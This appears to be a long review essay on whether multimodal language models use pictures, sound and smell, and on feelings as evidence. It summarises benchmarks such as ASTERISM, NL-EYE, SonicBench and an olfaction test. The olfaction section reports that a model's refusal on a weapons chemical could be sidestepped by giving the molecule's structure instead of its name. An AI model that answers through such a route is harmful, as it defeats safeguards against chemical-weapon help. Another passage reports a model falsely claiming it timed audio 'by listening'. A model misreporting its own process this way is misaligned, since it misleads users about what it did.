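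Another approach is to hide only part of the picture. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the open model LLaVA answered 94% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with the full picture, 88% with about half of it blacked out, and 78% with about three quarters blacked out. With no picture, it answered "no" every time and scored 50%. A model that relied on the text alone would not become steadily less accurate as more of the picture was hidden.

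Test designers can also write questions whose text does not give away the answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. On harder questions that the researchers wrote directly from the images, the open models got 10% to 16% right and the commercial ones 27% to 38%. So models use images, but they do much worse when all the information has to come from the image.

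### Whether models use every image

Explaining an event may require two pictures, such as photographs of a car before and after it was scratched. A test that removes every image can't show whether a model used both. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced all the images but one with plain grey, which kept the number and order of images the same.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first audited most of 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks, and a person settled disagreements. A single image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. In MaRVL, where the task is to check a statement against a pair of photographs, the combined figure was 56%.

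To measure how much a model gains from a single image, they defined a recovery ratio:

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only).

If a model scores 40% with the text alone, 55% with one image and 60% with all the images, ρ is 15/20, or 0.75. Lucky guesses and hints in the wording inflate the mirage score but not ρ, because ρ's formula subtracts the text-only score. Across 23 open models, the median ρ was 0.78 on questions the audit had rejected and 0.18 on those it had kept. This mostly confirms that the audit worked, since it had rejected questions for needing only one image.

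When a question needs several images, the models seem to settle on what one of them suggests. Cho and colleagues compared each wrong answer on such questions with the answers the same model gave when it had only one image. For three models, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers matched one of these, whereas a wrong option chosen at random would match 46% to 53% of the time. The pattern also held when they left out wrong answers that the model gave from the text alone. However, a wrong option that is tempting for any other reason would also be chosen both with one image and with several.

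Cho and colleagues think training encourages this shortcut, because reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer whether the model combined the images or used only one. Their alternative compares how probable each piece of the model's answer is given all the images with how probable it is given only the most helpful one. Pieces that only the full set makes probable get a larger share of the credit. This raised the scores of three open models by 2.6 to 6.0 points, and the gain over standard reinforcement learning was larger with all images visible than with one. Like AnchorSim, which made models depend on their latent vectors, this work suggests that developers have to reward models for using visual evidence to make them use it more.

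The kept, corrected and rewritten questions form the ASTERISM benchmark. On a subset of 400 questions that were especially hard for open models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Cho and colleagues did not test people on that subset, but their reviewers answered 94% of the rewritten questions correctly before seeing the answer key, which suggests that attentive people would do better than the models.

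Models have improved at this. A year earlier, in *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) showed models new photographs and computer-generated images and asked them to list the objects that two scenes shared. Most models could say whether an object was in a single image, but the best model, GPT-4o, gave the exact list of shared objects only 35% of the time.

### Pictures as evidence for an explanation

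In visual abduction, a model must infer what explains the scene in a picture, and the explanation is usually outside the frame. Sherlock (2022), by Jack Hessel and colleagues, was an early large test of this. According to *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), Sherlock combines real photographs with text but covers only common situations, so a model may be able to rely on what usually happens. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* therefore adds unusual scenes and outcomes.

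In *NL-EYE* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2024), the hypotheses are also pictures. Each of the 350 problems has three images, which two designers made with image generators. One shows an observation, such as a man with a broken leg. The other two show possible causes or consequences, such as a wet floor with a warning sign and one without, and the model must choose the more plausible. The man is more likely to have slipped where there was no sign.

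Many models tended to prefer the hypothesis in one position, either first or second. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time when the correct image came first and 16% when it came second. Ventura and colleagues therefore showed each problem in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure. A fixed rule that ignores the order, such as choosing the image whose top left pixel is brighter, scores about 50%.

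People scored 85%. Given three separate images, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and GPT-4 Vision 46%. GPT-4o scored 16%, but 60% when the three images were joined into one. So most of the leading models beat random guessing but not the pixel rule. When a model chose correctly, people accepted its explanation at most half the time, compared with 95% for explanations written by other people.

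Ventura and colleagues then replaced the images with the short descriptions that the designers had used to make them. GPT-4o scored 80% and Claude 3 Opus 81%, nearly as well as people who saw the images. GPT-4o scored only 29% to 40% with descriptions written by models. The models could judge the explanations, but they had trouble getting the evidence from the images.

But the designers also did part of the reasoning when they wrote the descriptions. Someone who writes "a wet floor without a warning sign" has already decided that the missing sign matters, unlike thousands of other details in the picture. Picking out the relevant detail is a large part of abduction from a picture.

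*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble with pictured problems. One task showed the paths of two balls and asked for a rating of whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. People's ratings agreed closely with one another. GPT-4 Vision gave the maximum rating every time, although ChatGPT 4 had correctly told Thagard what would happen to an apple without gravity. In a test with photographs of block towers, people were right only 66% of the time about whether a tower would stay up, and GPT-4 Vision did slightly better than chance.

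*AbductiveMLLM* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that forms hypotheses using pictures as well as words, with a separate component for each. On a set of visual abduction problems, it scored slightly higher than the same model with ordinary training, but still far below people. The scores measure how much the wording overlaps with explanations written by people, so they are a poor guide to whether an explanation is right.

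### What models of 2026 infer from pictures

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the newest broad successor to these tests. It has 288 tasks with images and 234 with silent videos. In one task, the model has to explain why someone in a video stops chasing a bus, and in another it has to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Models answer in their own words, which makes lucky guesses rarer than with multiple choice. Claude Opus 5 checked the answers against human-written criteria, and models from two other companies agreed with its decisions more than 95% of the time.

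The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by people and by some of the 25 models. The time and causes column covers what happened before, what made it happen and what will happen next.

| Solver | All tasks | Time and causes | Social understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
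| GPT-6 Astra, no image or video | 6.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

Scale Labs, which runs the public ranking, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to tell which model did better.

GPT-6 Astra's mirage score here is 6.6/53.6, or 0.12, so nearly everything it got right depended on the picture. On tasks that ask what happened earlier, the question raised by the scratch on Thagard's car, it solved 56% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 48% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 42%. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-6 Astra solved 64% at a lower setting and 50% at the one above it. Each type of task has only about 47 examples on average, so some of that difference is probably chance.

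Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misjudging something visible, such as a person's role or the size of a gap, and 41% to missing something the picture only implied. Only 5% were errors in reasoning from correctly identified facts. Sorting errors into these categories takes judgment, but the result fits NL-EYE, where models reasoned well once they had the right description.

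Models score much higher when they can examine the picture again. Guo and colleagues ran some models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model write code and work through many steps. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. Across the models they tried, scores on tasks about earlier events rose by 18.9 points. The images already contained the evidence for these tasks, but the models had not extracted it in a single pass. The models made no fewer mistakes about depth, since enlarging a flat picture doesn't reveal which of two overlapping objects is nearer.

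The human score is biased upward because the designers discarded 85% of the tasks they wrote and kept only those whose answers every reviewer agreed on. The benchmark therefore measures how often models match people where people agree with one another. That is a fair test of everyday inference from pictures, but it excludes puzzling cases where careful people would disagree.

### What people see in the same time

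Whether a model appears better or worse than people can also depend on how the people view the pictures. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, found that about half of 101 benchmark reports included no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit. They gave 960 two-option questions from ten benchmarks to 120 people. The 100 who took part online got 67% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. They got 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

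The biggest discrepancy was on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. People scored 99% in the test's original report but at most 61% in this study, probably because they could not enlarge the pictures. Most of the questions that strong models got right and people got wrong came from V* and two other benchmarks that involve fine detail or real-world scenes. On these benchmarks, the models may have had better access to the evidence than people.

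Kang and colleagues also compared which questions people and models got wrong. Some of the 20 models encode the picture before they receive any information about the question, and their mistakes resembled those of people who had only glimpsed the picture. Models that process the picture and question together, as current chatbots do, on average made mistakes more like those of people who had read the question first and taken their time. A model that ignored the picture would be unlikely to fail on the same questions as people, though the similarity doesn't establish that models search a picture as people do.

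## Sound and smell

Models can take in pictures, though they miss much of what the pictures show. They can take in recordings in much the same way, through an audio encoder, but they have no such route for smell. A camera stores amounts of red, green and blue, and a microphone stores air pressure, but an odour is a mixture of molecules, and nobody has found a short list of numbers that determines how a mixture will smell. Gas sensors exist, but each type responds to its own set of substances, so odours have no standard file format as photographs and songs do.

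People also write less about smell. English speakers tend to describe a smell by naming its source ("it smells like oranges"), and in the Mandarin word ratings, few words brought smell to mind more strongly than any other sense.

Sound and smell therefore test the competing views differently. If people's writing records what they learn through their senses, a text-only model should be able to compare sounds it has only read about. If encoders add information that text lacks, an audio model should do better than a model given only a transcript whenever the answer depends on the sound itself. Developers have no standard encoder for smell, so tests of smell show how far a model can get without one.

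### What text-only models know about sound

*AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo et al., 2025) tests language models with 6,732 written questions about sound. Most ask which of two named sounds is higher, longer or louder. The answers on length and loudness come from measurements of labelled recordings. Other questions ask which animal makes a given noise, such as "meow", or what is happening in a described scene.

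The table gives percentages of correct answers. Qwen3 is a language model without audio input. Qwen3-Omni, from the same family and of the same size, can take in recordings but received only text here. Ok and colleagues built the AIR-CoT system.

| Task | Always choosing the commonest answer | Qwen3 | Qwen3-Omni | AIR-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch | 52.1 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 83.9 |
| Longer duration | 56.1 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
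| Louder | 57.3 | 50.1 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Animal noises | 26.7 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| Described scenes | 25.3 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

People often write "meow" near "cat", but they rarely write down which of two everyday noises lasts longer. GPT models matched people's loudness judgments well when given decibel values, which these questions don't include. The questions themselves may also explain some of the errors, since the loudness of a recorded bark depends on how close the dog was to the microphone. Ok and colleagues call such tasks trivial for people but report no human scores.

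Audio training made little difference when the question was in text. Qwen3-Omni's largest lead over Qwen3 was five points, on pitch. The study of drawing code found a similar result for images.

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, examined text-only models' internal vectors instead of asking the models questions. For each of 100 kinds of sound, such as fireworks and bass guitar, they took a language model's vector for a phrase ("the sound of fireworks") and an audio model's vectors for recordings. They trained a simple mapping on 70 of the kinds to bring each phrase close to its recordings. They then tested recordings of the other 30 kinds, checking whether the right phrase was among the nearest three of 144. Guessing would succeed 2.1% of the time (3/144).

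Most of the language models did much better than that. The best was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. When it was paired with an audio model trained without labels, the right phrase was among the nearest three for 78% of the bass guitar recordings, but was the nearest for only 19%. For fireworks, the figures were 55% and 4%. Both models placed fireworks near thunder and gunshots. GPT-2 XL had learned from text roughly which sounds are alike, but seldom enough to identify the exact one. Researchers found the same when they compared text with photographs.

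### Sounds a model imagines

AIR-CoT starts from a text-only Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Ok and colleagues trained it to mark any phrase in its reasoning that calls for a sound. At each mark, the program stops writing and passes the phrase to CLAP, a model that learned to match recordings with captions. CLAP returns a vector, which the program adds to the reasoning before continuing. The vector represents the phrase using what CLAP learned from recordings, and no actual sound is produced.

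The original Qwen model got 42.5% of the pitch questions right, and AIR-CoT got 83.9%. But ordinary training on the same examples reached 75.3%, so the imagined sound accounts for at most 9 of the 41 points gained. Accuracy on duration and loudness stayed close to chance. Ok and colleagues attribute this to CLAP's vectors, which capture what a sound is but not how long or loud it is. They don't report replacing the vectors with noise, a check that several systems for latent visual reasoning failed.

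*Imagine to Hear* (2025) describes an earlier system that generates real audio. It picks out short phrases that may involve a sound in a question, generates a clip for each, and feeds the clips to a language model. In Ok and colleagues' tests, it scored 75.6% on pitch but only 24.7% on animal noises, which was lower than the score of a program that always gave the same answer. Of these systems, it is the closest to the man who imagines a book falling on carpet, but it has no recording to explain, so it never compares an imagined sound with a real one.

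### Whether audio models hear or read

Speech contains words, so a model could often answer questions about a recording by turning it into text internally and ignoring everything else in the sound. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored .588 on reasoning questions when given speech and .589 when given an exact transcript.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tests whether audio models work this way by comparing them with pipelines in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model answers from it. Each pipeline used the same language model as its audio model, so that differences in general ability would not distort the result. One audio model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When both put a news story under the wrong topic, out of four possible topics, they chose the same wrong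 one 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. Billa also found the words of the transcript in Ultravox's internal vectors, and evidence that the audio models needed this text to do the tasks. Another audio model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its pipeline much less often.

An audio model should have the advantage when the answer depends on tone of voice. On recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the best pipeline scored 51.8%, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (51.9%) and higher than the three open audio models (between 30% and 44%). Gemini beat the pipeline on sarcasm, 68.1% to 60.0%, so it probably picked up something from the voices.

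*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether audio models could recognize a speaker's emotion without help from the words. Actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, the models scored 16% to 23%, below the 33% that a program would have scored by always naming the most common emotion.

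In the Spanish speech test *ESCUCHA* (2026), a pipeline that passed transcripts to a small text-only Qwen model scored 60.0%, beating every audio model except Qwen3-Omni, which scored 74.4%. The same small Qwen model scored 41.0% with neither recording nor transcript, where guessing would score 23%. Two text-only Gemma models, also without either, scored close to chance, mainly because they declined to answer a third to a half of the questions. A low score without the recording may therefore mean only that the model was unwilling to guess.

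### Benchmarks with the recording removed

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open audio models on three well-known benchmarks, with and without the recordings. This is the audio version of an image-free test. The last column shows the share of the models' lead over guessing that remained without the recordings. Like the corrected mirage score for images, it corrects for lucky guesses.

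| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 42% |

One MMAU question asks the model to identify the source of "the moo sound", which it can do without the recording. How much the recordings mattered depended on the benchmark as well as the kind of sound. On MMAU-Pro's 1,047 questions about sounds other than speech and music, the models scored 44.5% with the recordings and 41.6% without them. On MMAU, removing the recordings lowered scores by about 26 points on questions about such sounds and 19 points on questions about music. Scores on speech questions fell by 25 to 28 points on all three benchmarks, so these questions are the most dependable tests of listening.

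Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into equal pieces and asked the question again with each piece. Of the questions that needed audio, only 3% to 4% could not be answered from any single piece, so they conclude that the benchmarks rarely require the whole recording. But luck could explain much of this result, because a question counted as answerable if any one piece led to a right answer. A model guessing at random among four options for each of five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time.

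Models can also answer some questions about a recording from a written caption. *AuDiR* (2026) reports an experiment from another benchmark, STAR-Bench, in which models received machine-written captions instead of audio. Scores fell by only 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, but by 31.5% and 35.2% on the two parts of STAR-Bench, whose questions depend on details that captions leave out.

Medical recordings are a harder case because a murmur is difficult to put into words. In *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 60.5% to 38.1% when the researchers removed the audio, so it was using the recordings. Audio Flamingo 3's score fell only from 24.1% to 21.0%.

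### Pitch, loudness and direction

Some tests use sounds that carry no useful words. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,400 two-option questions about 12 basic properties of sound, for example which of two clips is louder or whether a sound is near or far. The differences were large enough for people to hear easily, and three people averaged 91% on a sample of 240 questions. The best of 36 systems, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. No system exceeded 60% on direction, distance or velocity.

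People found it easier to compare two sounds than to judge one alone. For loudness, they scored 97% on comparisons and 77% on single clips. The models weren't consistently better at comparisons, which suggests that they weren't comparing the two sounds directly. Written reasoning seldom helped the models. When asked whether a clip was longer than 2.4 seconds, one model wrote that it had worked out the length "by listening and timing" and got 2.5 seconds, but its answer was wrong.

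*VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026), published in October, is an even simpler test. Each of its 21,600 clips is a spoken sentence in which one property, such as volume, changes, and the model has to say whether it increases or decreases. Six people averaged 94.4% and got every volume question right. Of the five models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash, the best averaged 51.8%. Even when plain tones replaced the speech, no model reached 70% on any property.

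Both teams trained probes to find where the models lose information. Sun and colleagues found that simple probes on the audio encoders' output scored at least 60% overall, while most of the complete models stayed around 50%. So the encoders captured some of the differences, but the rest of the system failed to use them. Ryu and Yanaka found the same for volume and background noise, which a probe could still detect in the last layers. Other properties became harder to detect from one layer to the next. This is evidence that adding an encoder is not enough. A model also needs training that rewards it for using what the encoder captures, as it does with pictures.

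Models look much better when a test also covers knowledge and memory. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 5,306 audio questions covering five abilities from a standard psychological theory of intelligence. On a sample of 640 questions answered by 24 people, six models beat the human average overall, but all of them trailed people on auditory processing, the ability closest to hearing. The overall ranking is a rough guide, because one of the five scores rewards a model for using few reasoning tokens, which people don't have.

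In one RAIL task, a model must work out what a device does from the sound of it running, which resembles the mechanic's rattle. But most of these benchmarks test whether a model can label or compare sounds. They show whether the model has the evidence needed for an explanation, and it often doesn't for anything subtler than speech. Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in RAIL, so current systems may do better.

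### A thousand questions about smell

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 model configurations on 1,010 text questions drawn from published research on odour. Some configurations are the same model with different reasoning settings, and none could search the web. The table gives the highest score by any configuration on each of the eight tasks when the questions identified compounds by name.

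| Task | Questions | Best score (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this molecule smell at all? | 175 | 92.0 | 50 |
| Which of four words best describes its smell? | 175 | 80.0 | 25 |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | 74.9 | 50 |
| Which of two molecules smells more pleasant? | 175 | 74.9 | 50 |
| Which of four things gives off these molecules? | 30 | 80.0 | 25 |
| Which smell receptors does it activate? | 80 | 52.8 | – |
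| Which of 138 descriptors apply? | 100 | 42.2 | – |
| How similar do two mixtures smell? | 100 | 35.0 | 25 |

The tasks on receptors and on the 138 descriptors can have several right answers, so Makri and colleagues gave partial credit:

F1 = 2 × correct choices / (number chosen + number of right answers).

For example, people describe 2,3-dimethylpentanal as "ethereal" and "green". GPT-5 Pro chose eight words, of which only "green" was right, so it scored 2 × 1 / (8 + 2), or 0.2.

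Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting had the best average score across the eight tasks, 64.4%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 62.2%, and Llama 3.3 scored lowest, at 52.7%. Longer reasoning added about two points at most. On the six tasks with a single right answer, Claude averaged 71%, compared with 37.5% expected from guessing. Makri and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether a person would score above or below 64.4%, though many people would struggle with questions about receptors.

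The models tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Of the 830 questions with a single right answer, all 21 configurations solved the same 47%, and none solved another 14%. People rate the smell of hexan-2-one as far stronger than that of pyrazine (72 versus 21 on a scale of 100), but o3, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose pyrazine. Some chemical relatives of pyrazine are known for their strong smell, which may have misled the models. When models from different companies make the same errors, the cause is probably the text they were all trained on.

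### Carvone and the case for reasoning from structure

Makri and colleagues asked the models each question twice, once with the compound's name and once with its structure in a notation called SMILES. In SMILES, hexan-2-one is CCCCC(=O)C, a chain of six carbon atoms with an oxygen atom attached to the second from the end. Every model configuration did better with names. The gain ranged from 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.9 for Llama 3.3 and averaged about 7. Makri and colleagues infer that the models mostly recall what people have written about a compound and reason little about the molecule.

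Carvone is an example of what reasoning from a molecule's structure to its smell would involve. Its two mirror-image forms have the same atoms joined by the same bonds, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Their SMILES strings differ only in whether one carbon atom is marked @ or @@. To predict the difference in smell from the structure, a model would have to work out each form's three-dimensional shape from that mark, judge which smell receptors the shape fits (the receptors also have a handedness), and know how the resulting pattern of receptor activity smells. Carvone itself would be a poor test question because so many chemistry textbooks mention it.

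Some of the models' written reasoning supports the word-association interpretation. "Spicy" was one of the hardest descriptors, and 11 of the 21 configurations never applied it correctly. In the two successes that Makri and colleagues describe, the model went from the compound's name to a better-known one, for example from 1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde to perillaldehyde and then to cumin.

But the gap between names and structures is weaker evidence than it seems, because many chemical names also describe structures. "Hexan-2-one" means a chain of six carbons with an oxygen double-bonded to the second. A model may do better with names because it interprets SMILES less accurately, which would explain Llama's large gap.

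Among the strongest models, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all kept over 95% of their score when given structures instead of names. They might have reasoned from the structures, or translated them into names and then recalled the smells. An accidental result hints at translation. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether the nerve agent tabun has an odour when given either its name or its structure, so the model or a safety filter had apparently recognised the molecule from its structure. For a more obscure chemical used to make weapons, it refused when given the name but answered when given the structure. It may therefore recognise well-known molecules and have to work out the rest, but two compounds are very little evidence.

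To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the models on molecules whose smell nobody has described in print, ideally in mirror-image pairs. People could then smell the molecules after the models had made their predictions.

The receptor task gives some evidence of how models reason about biology. One candidate was a mutated receptor that many of the compounds activate. The Claude models treated the receptor as disabled by the mutation and never chose it in the 24 questions where it was a correct answer. GPT-5.2 Pro started from the same assumption but questioned it in its written reasoning, and chose the receptor in 19 of the 24.

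### Why mixtures defeat the models

Most odours outside a laboratory are mixtures, and the models did worst on these. Each question lists two mixtures of 2 to 10 molecules and asks how similar they smell. There are four possible answers, from strongly similar to strongly dissimilar, and each is right for 25 of the 100 pairs. The top score, by one setting of DeepSeek Reasoner, was 35%. This is modest, since guessing gives 25% and the best of 21 configurations could beat that by luck. DeepSeek reached 35% mainly by answering "strongly dissimilar" more often than the other models did.

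In their written reasoning, the models count the molecules that the two mixtures have in common. For similar mixtures, about 85% of the answers were right when the two shared nine molecules, but almost none were when they shared two or fewer. The shortcut fails because mixtures can smell alike without sharing ingredients, just as red and green light together can look the same as pure yellow light. Of the 25 pairs that people found strongly similar, nine had no molecule in common. In one of those nine, people found that a mixture containing toluene and ethylpyrazine smelled much like one containing benzaldehyde and methyl anthranilate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro called them strongly dissimilar.

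No configuration did better than chance on pairs of smells that people judged at all similar. The models treated a mixture as a list of separate smells, but its odour comes from all the molecules acting on the receptors together. Text seldom describes this combined effect for an arbitrary mixture.

### Models built for odour

Researchers have built other systems specifically to predict smell. Makri and colleagues describe one called the Principal Odor Map, which represents a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds and learns from human descriptions how different arrangements smell. It described odours about as well as people do, and its developers applied it to roughly 500,000 molecules.

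A later system called POMMIX combines such representations of a mixture's ingredients, and its predictions correlated at .78 with people's judgments of how similar mixtures smell. The best language models reached about .35 on the benchmark's mixtures. In predicting how strongly single molecules smell, they reached about .55, close to the specialised systems. Molecular structures therefore contain part of the necessary information, and a program can learn to extract it from human ratings, but general language models have had little training of that kind.

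Asking a language model in several languages also helped. Makri and colleagues translated the task with 138 descriptors into 21 languages and counted how often each descriptor appeared in a model's answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a descriptor that applied outranked one that didn't 86% of the time. They suggest that different languages may preserve different knowledge about smell. But 21 answers in English would also give a finer ranking than one, so part of the gain may come from asking more often.

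### Noses, photographs and sensors

In Sniff AI, a 2024 study that Makri and colleagues summarise, people smelled scents and described them, and a system based on a language model tried to identify each scent from the description. It succeeded 27.5% of the time. It favoured scents such as lemon and peppermint and regularly failed on rosemary. The result could reflect the limits of the system's knowledge or of how well people describe smells.

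In *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) showed 2,987 photographs of food to 8,382 people, who rated how good the food would taste, smell, feel and sound. For each sense, people said they could tell from the picture more than 90% of the time, but their ratings often disagreed. One person's smell rating had a reliability of only .19, but averaging the ratings of about 21 people per picture raised it to .83, which is good enough to train a model on.

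Ishraq and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open Google model, on these ratings, and overall its predictions correlated better with people's ratings than those of the other models they tried. They warn that a model can have a small average error and still be useless, because most ratings cluster around one value and a model could predict that value every time. The task also differs from smelling, because nobody in the study smelled the food and the scale runs from "very bad" to "very good". A model might do fairly well just by judging whether a dish looks appetising.

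None of the studies described here gave a language model a reading from a chemical sensor, and neither did any of the 15 earlier works that Makri and colleagues compare with their benchmark. The closest task is naming a source from its molecules. One question lists nine compounds and gives cheese, melon, bread and strawberry as possible sources. Makri and colleagues quote answers from three models, all of which correctly chose melon. A laboratory instrument can produce a list of compounds, so a model could reason from chemical evidence without anyone having smelled the sample.

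The benchmark takes its lists from a published database and supplies the possible answers. A stricter test would give the model readings from new samples, such as the air in a room with an overheating cable, and ask it to explain them without offering options. Researchers could then swap the readings between questions to see whether the explanations changed with them.

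## Bodily and emotional states

Unlike smells and sounds, feelings start inside the reasoner. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may call the doctor even though all the patient's readings are normal, treating her own unease as evidence about the patient. To do the same, a language model would need something like unease and a way to draw conclusions from it.

### How people use feelings as evidence

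In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published a study in which interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave higher ratings on sunny days. But when the interviewer first asked about the weather, people called on rainy days gave ratings about as high as everyone else's. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as information when answering the question, unless they notice that the mood has an irrelevant cause.

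This idea became known as affect as information. According to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), researchers use it mostly for judgments about emotional matters, complex information or decisions under time pressure. The weather result has not held up well. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared life-satisfaction ratings from more than a million Americans with the local weather and found no reliable link, and later experiments that induced moods mostly found small effects or none. The design is still useful because it separates a feeling that merely influences a judgment from one that a person weighs as evidence. Someone who weighs a feeling as evidence should discount it on learning that the rain caused it.

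The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions also guide decisions. On his account, a person who experiences a bad outcome comes to associate the situation with the bodily state that the outcome caused. He called this link a somatic marker. When a similar situation comes up, the body reacts again and steers the person away before they have worked out why.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional large penalties meant that players lost $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card, and players gained $250 overall for every ten. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and the researchers reported that this happened before the players could say which decks were bad. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain didn't sweat in anticipation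 and kept choosing the bad decks.

The main criticism came from Tiago Maia and James McClelland in 2004. They asked players more detailed questions during the game and found that those who chose well could nearly always explain why one deck was better, so the sweating might have resulted from what the players knew. Damasio also thought the brain could skip the body and activate its own representation of a bodily state, as if the reaction had happened. If so, a machine might not need a racing heart when it makes a decision, although Damasio assumed that the brain had once had a body to learn from.

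In both theories the feeling is evidence about something else. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the feeling is itself an inference. In her account, the brain uses past experience to explain vague signals from the body, and the explanation is the emotion. She describes a date on which she felt flushed, with a fluttering stomach, and decided that she was attracted to the man, when in fact she had flu.

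Sun's *A two-tier model of abduction* treats Barrett's theory as abduction in two steps. The brain first settles, without deliberate effort, on a general feeling, such as unpleasant agitation, that accounts for the bodily signals. The person then classifies that feeling as fear or anger, and can revise this judgment. Many researchers reject Barrett's theory and hold that basic emotions such as fear have dedicated brain circuits. But the flu story shows that people at least sometimes explain their bodily signals, and can get the explanation wrong.

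### Knowledge, internal states and bodily signals

The question "does a model have feelings it can reason from?" mixes up three possibilities. A model may have learned facts about feelings, such as that tired drivers brake late. It may have an internal state that acts like a feeling, for example if a pattern in its vectors made its work more careless as a task went on. Or it may receive a signal from a body, such as the motor temperature of a robot it controls.

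Knowledge, signals and feelings can each occur without the others. People born unable to feel pain can know a great deal about it, and a thermostat receives a signal without knowing anything. Most of the evidence on language models concerns knowledge, and a smaller, more recent part concerns internal states.

### What models know about feelings

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. A typical question describes a conflict at work and asks for the most effective response. The models averaged about 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests and gave both versions to people. The new tests were about as clear and realistic as the originals, and people's scores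 on the two correlated at .46.

This shows good knowledge of which answers experts endorse. The tests are multiple choice and entirely in words, so a person could also do well on them by reading widely about emotions. Models perform less evenly on other tests. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, GPT-4 scored one standard deviation above the average person on understanding emotions but below people in some other areas, and its explanations did not always match its answers. The researchers ran the test only three times.

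*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) applied Schwarz and Clore's theory to models directly. A narrator described an action while expressing an emotion, and four open models rated how acceptable the action was. Positive emotions raised the ratings of all four on average. Negative emotions lowered them for three and slightly raised them for the fourth. But the emotion was the narrator's, and the models read about it in the text. They could use it as evidence without having a feeling of their own, just as a person might judge a friend's behaviour less harshly because the friend sounds proud.

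Tests about the body are harder to interpret. In *Bodily maps of emotions* (2014), 701 people coloured in silhouettes to show where they felt more or less activity in response to emotional words, stories, films or faces. The maps differed between emotions. According to *Listen to your inner body*, people feel fear mainly in the chest and abdomen, anger in the head and arms, and happiness all over the body.

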